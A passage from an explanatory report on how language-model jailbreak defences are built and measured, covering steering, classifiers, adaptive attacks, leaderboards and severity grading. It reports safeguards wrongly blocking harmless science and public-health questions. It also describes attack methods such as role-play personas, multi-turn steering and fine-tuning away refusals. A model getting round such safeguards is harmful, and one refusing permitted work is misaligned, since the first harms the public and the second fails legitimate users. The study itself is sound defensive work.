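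Two alternatives looked better at the largest scale, 800,000 tokens of mathematics. ORPO, which adds a penalty that pushes safe and unsafe replies apart, held attack success to 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the test problems. Inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model links that behaviour to being asked for it. With this method, attack success was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

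Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages only weakly support their recommendation of inoculation prompting as a practical default. On the mathematics data, attack success across all training lengths averaged 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other, well inside the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so operators need to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning.

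### Steering without a fixed direction

Neither large comparison tested steering. Earlier steering methods push activations along a fixed direction, such as the Assistant Axis, and Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, argue that different jailbreaks change activations too differently for one direction to suit them all. Their method instead watches how the model distributes its attention. As it writes each token, a model gives a weight to each earlier token it draws on. For weights *p*₁ to *p*ₖ that sum to 1, the normalised entropy

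*H* = −(1 / log *k*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

is 0 if all the attention falls on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly over all *k*.

TERM first measures the average entropy at one layer while the model reads the prompt, then keeps measuring while it writes. If attention becomes more spread out than it was during the prompt and stays that way, a running signal *C* rises from 0 towards 1. The method multiplies the layer's contribution to the model's computation by

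ω = max(−1, 1 − β*C*),

where β sets the strength. With β = 2, a signal of 0.25 halves the layer's contribution, and a signal of 0.75 reverses it at half strength. The reversal turns out to be essential. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full method blocked 97% of attacks, a version that could only weaken the layer blocked 42%, and the undefended model blocked 38%.

The team tested seven attacks on three open models. The table gives attack success and over-refusal in per cent.

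| Model | All seven attacks: before | After | AIM persona: before | After | Multilingual: before | After | Over-refusal: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 3.0 | 43 | 11 | 78 | 3 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 1.6 | 8 | 0 | 86 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7 | 10.7 | 94 | 17 | 99 | 10 | 13.7 | 6.8 |

This defence reduced both attack success and over-refusal, whereas most defences in this report reduce one but increase the other. The defended model ran at 94% of its normal speed, and judges preferred its everyday answers about as often as those of the undefended model.

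The gains were smaller on most of the other models tested. On Qwen3 8B, attack success fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%, and the AIM persona still worked 55% of the time. On Qwen3 14B, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The method also depends on choosing a suitable layer for each model. The team looked for layers where attention entropy separates harmful requests from school mathematics problems, but these two sets of prompts differ in much more than harmfulness. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about TERM might look for prompts that keep the model's attention as concentrated as it was at the start.

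### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

The researchers used an existing kind of attack, a loop that proposes prompts, observes how the defended model responds and uses the result to improve the next proposals. For each defence, they ran the loop with whichever method seemed most promising: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the fixed set of older attacks had never worked. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the judge had not scored them wrongly.

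One of the 12 defences was RPO, an optimised string that a developer adds to the prompt. Adaptive attacks beat it 96% to 98% of the time. RPO was weak even against attacks that weren't adapted to it. Luo and Han found that it cut their success by only 2.2%. The other two defences based on prompting target prompt injection. Older attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

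Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Earlier research on image classifiers supports this standard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences against altered images, although the designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Designers may stop looking for weaknesses too soon when they test their own defences.

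Luo and Han argue that choosing attacks separately for each defence could make the comparison look rigged, and that running every attack against every defence costs too much. Their query budgets are also realistic, since a company may notice an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored cost, and argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware.

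Both positions are reasonable because they rest on different tests. The 97.4% cut estimates how much a layered system protects against people who copy known prompts, while the adaptive results show what a determined attacker with time and money can do to a single defence. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their rates can't be applied to a combination of six. None of these comparisons includes an adaptive attack on a full combination of defences like the one Luo and Han recommend.

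Guards can fall behind new attacks even if no one targets them specifically. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring showed that it was missing role-play prompts and requests written in classical Chinese or mathematical notation. *DARWIN* (2026) addresses this problem by continually retraining a guard on the output of an attack program that also keeps changing. The resulting guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful items (its recall) across nine test sets. This figure doesn't measure how often the guard wrongly flagged harmless items.

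### One million messages

Harmful prompts make up a much larger share of test sets than of real chatbot traffic, so a guard that rarely makes errors in tests can still block mostly harmless messages in use. Suppose the museum guide's operator handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. If the guard catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages, it blocks 950 attempts and 9,990 harmless messages, so fewer than one in eleven blocked messages is an attack.

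In general, the share of blocked messages that are harmful is

*hT* / (*hT* + (1 − *h*)*F*),

where *h* is the share of all messages that are harmful, *T* is the share of harmful messages the guard catches, and *F* is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks. The table keeps *h* at 0.1% and *T* at 95%.

| False-positive rate | Attempts blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
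|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, about 99% of the messages blocked by the guard with a 1% false-positive rate would be harmful. The two cases differ only in the mix of messages.

The 8% that Luo and Han measured doesn't belong in this table, because the XSTest prompts are all borderline cases. If 1% of the museum's harmless messages were that ambiguous and the guards never blocked the others, an 8% rate would mean about 800 wrong blocks in the million, and the light pair's 1.2% about 120. The real numbers would probably be higher, since the fall in AlpacaEval scores suggests that guards also block some everyday instructions.

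Adding guards increases wrong blocks if any one of them can block a message. Three guards that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, independently, would together block about 3% of them (1 − 0.99³), affecting nearly 30,000 people in the example. The operator could instead block a message only when two guards flag it. If the second guard flagged 95% of the real attempts caught by the first and only 10% of its false alarms, wrong blocks would fall from 9,990 to 999, and the system would still stop about 900 of the 1,000 attempts. But an attacker would then need to get past only one of the two guards.

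## How deployed models hold up

The companies that sell access to the strongest models run several layers of defence at once, much like Luo and Han's best combination, and adjust them based on real traffic. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) trace the most robust of these systems to 2025, when Anthropic added constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI deployed layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent in July. Anthropic has published details of how its classifiers work and what their drawbacks are.

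### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content a filter should allow or block. It is separate from the document of the same name that Anthropic uses to train Claude's values. For the museum guide, the list might allow questions about how the quiz is scored and block tomorrow's answers.

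A language model then writes many example requests and replies for each entry on the list. Anthropic translates the examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the filter trains on some of the unusual forms that a chat model's safety training tends to miss. The training data also includes harmless requests, so the filter learns not to block them. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

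Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's message. The other checks the reply as the chat model writes it, estimating after each token whether the full reply will be harmful. It can stop a harmful reply partway through, so the system doesn't have to withhold every reply until it is complete.

### What the trials found

In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype set of classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to 4.4%, from 86% without classifiers.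 It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7%.

Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The two trials involved similar amounts of effort but different versions of the system, so it is hard to say why only the second produced a universal jailbreak. Still, the result shows that a few thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak gives only weak assurance that none exists.

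*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads the question and the reply together. This fixes a weakness in the first system, which read replies without the question. A reply can look innocent on its own, especially if the user has agreed on a code with the model.

Running such a classifier on everything would be expensive, so a cheap check reads all the traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Part of the cheap check is a probe on the chat model's own activations, which the model has computed anyway. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the larger classifier costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

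*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

If the first stage uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the second uses 100, and 2% of exchanges are passed on, the average is 3 units instead of 100. The first stage can also flag too many exchanges, because its false alarms use some extra computing but don't block anyone.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their system used 40 times less compute than applying the full classifier to every exchange and refused 0.05% of production traffic. That is 500 refusals per million messages, whereas the 2025 version added about 3,800. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

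That last result depends on a strict standard for a successful attack, under which a method that got seven good answers would not count. The classifiers also cover only a few subjects, mainly weapons capable of mass casualties, and for most other harms Claude still depends on its trained refusals. The testers were human, but in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report that an automated search produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The search is flagged many times before it succeeds, so a developer who watches for patterns across an account's messages has a good chance of noticing it.

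### Hours of expert work

The institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, also measures safeguards by how long its experts need to beat them. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But the time needed to beat safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

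I find the time needed to discover a jailbreak more informative than a success rate, because it stays meaningful even when every system eventually breaks. But someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum doesn't repeat the seven hours it took to find, so the developer also has to find and block the method before it spreads. The figures predate the models in the rest of this section.

### Where to set the threshold

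A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the system blocks it. Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on that choice. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a jailbreak that unlocked its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic suspended access for everybody and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", a figure that covers only that technique.

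Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers aim to block the two most dangerous groups, but with a wide margin they also block a large fraction of the third, which includes scanning public systems, and some benign requests.

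Margins like this also block harmless questions from honest users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.2% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and 55.6% when the testers counted those blocks as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

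In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still bars dual-use work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A cut that large suggests the original threshold was much too strict, at least for biology.

Some checks avoid this problem because they don't block anything. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe one that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to rate the conversation for possible misuse and give it a priority for human review. This takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would be too high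 for a filter, but it is manageable when reviewers read the highest-priority conversations first. Because the stronger classifier's labels are the reference, the figures don't include misuse that both systems miss.

### Four models under the same attacks

Developers mostly test their own safeguards, by their own criteria. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran one set of attacks against flagship models from four companies. Timm and colleagues collected and adapted 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. The techniques include role-play, translation, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, and can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

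The test requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in stages, first on 8 requests per domain, then 24, then all 72. A combination had to succeed on at least half the requests in each of the first two stages to advance. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

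| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About one in 16 random combinations was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Finding a universal combination for the cyber domain alone cost $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model, so an attacker who did would probably find more universal ones.

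Newer versions were not reliably safer. The expert combinations found biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but not in Grok 4.5, yet they found at least as many jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 in every other domain. They also found none in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first screen with less reasoning than the others, and Gemini had a lower limit on reply length. Neither difference can explain the gap, because Timm and colleagues expect less reasoning to make a model easier to jailbreak, and very few replies came near the limit.

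### What "held" means

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that no combination in the test was universal against them, though some individual requests may still have succeeded. Many untested combinations could also still work. If a share *q* of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *q*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. The random test therefore can't rule out shares below 0.3%, or up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations.

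The judge makes the standard stricter still. On 600 replies that people had labelled, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, a jailbreak that truly worked on a share α of requests would have a measured rate of

0.764α + 0.023(1 − α),

which reaches 75% only when α is about 98%. The error rates varied by domain and model, so the 98% is rough. Still, a method that worked on nine requests out of ten could easily have failed to count. This affects all four models, and so it does little to the ranking.

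Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including the automated search from the AI Security Institute. They expect such attacks to work better against the most robust models but cost more. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, or test models using tools. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

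FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defence that some competitor already uses. The two clean results make this plausible. But the comparison scores models only on harmful requests, and Fable 5's trouble with science questions suggests that part of its strength came from blocking too much. A fairer comparison would also report how often each model refuses harmless requests, alongside how hard it is to break.

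### Steering a conversation

FAR.AI's follow-up messages were fixed in advance, whereas a person reads each reply and decides what to ask next. In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco tested this kind of attack on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that they got information about biological weapons from all three within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, with success rates as high as 88%.

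A museum visitor could do the same thing by asking which exhibits are popular, then which ones make good quiz questions, then what a fair question about the third one might be. Each message is harmless, so a filter that checks them one at a time would block none of them. The filter has to check the whole conversation to detect what the messages are leading to.

Cisco's result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's, because the 88% is the highest rate, not the average, and getting some information about a weapon is easier than getting specific, usable answers to three-quarters of a long list of requests. Still, the single-message results alone make the strongest models look safer than they are. According to the same article, Claude also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a safeguard can fail to stop a persistent attacker and still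 block people it should help.

### The newest models

The four models that FAR.AI tested now have successors. The security company Gray Swan tests new releases with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the percentage chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
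| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These low rates are for single attempts. At 1.4% per attempt, a set of 50 independent attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra could include at least one success up to about half the time. The rates also aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a single break is far easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants had no successful attempts, a big change from 2023, when novices got past GPT-3.5 with improvised role-play.

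Testing only a finished product can miss a weakness in the underlying model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, both with and without OpenAI's external classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when the classifiers were off. With the full safeguards on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused all the requests without the classifiers. Had the weakness gone unnoticed, the product would have relied on the classifiers alone to block those requests.

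Results like these can also go out of date even without a new model release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that the organisation now sends to many models at regular intervals. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 in July is also only weak evidence about Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November with its own safeguards.

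### Models that anyone can download

Most of the protections described so far are separate from the chat model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are published without the filters. The download includes only the safeguards trained into the model, which are the easiest to attack. Users can fine-tune away the refusals or erase the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

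In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but each attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The team estimates that the attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

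The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters or blocked a known prompt, so publishing the weights didn't make this failure unavoidable. DeepSeek can still fix the service, but not the copies people have downloaded. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of their harmful test requests, which gives some idea of how usable the jailbroken model is.

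For now, open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, filters on a closed model keep a new cyber ability away from attackers for about half a year, until an open model has it too. That delay is useful for repairing software.

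### Grading a jailbreak

A jailbreak that helps an expert attack a power grid calls for a different response from one that makes a chatbot swear, but developers and outside researchers often disagree about how serious a finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies contest the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't promise to act. As the head of FAR.AI, Gleave is an interested party, though one with a lot of experience. The article also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

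In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared system for rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is based on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws and decide which to repair first.

Anthropic had published a draft scale of its own after it restored Fable 5, for cybersecurity only, and it shows how such a rating can work in practice. Anthropic scores four things:

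- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different attacks the same method helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to use the method once someone has it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. For example, a visitor who tricks the museum guide into revealing answers already on a poster in the lobby has gained nothing, even if the trick is easy and widely known.

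Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before any tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

It makes sense to measure gain against what is already available, but one company's poorly defended model can then make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less serious. If that model will give the same help for $24, a jailbreak of a better-defended model adds little and gets a low score. The scale is still good for deciding what to fix first, but it is less suited to judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because the score depends partly on what other companies do.

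### Holding back a release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the potential for misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

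In June, a government forced action after Fable 5 was already public, but this time the developer chose to hold back general release. Acting before release matters most when a jailbreak is easy to copy, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

A pause by one company doesn't affect Grok 4.5 or the copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro already on people's machines. A pause meant to let safeguards catch up also needs a test for whether they have caught up. Anthropic could tie the end of the pause to a figure that outsiders can check, such as the number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, and to a limit on how many harmless requests the filters may block.
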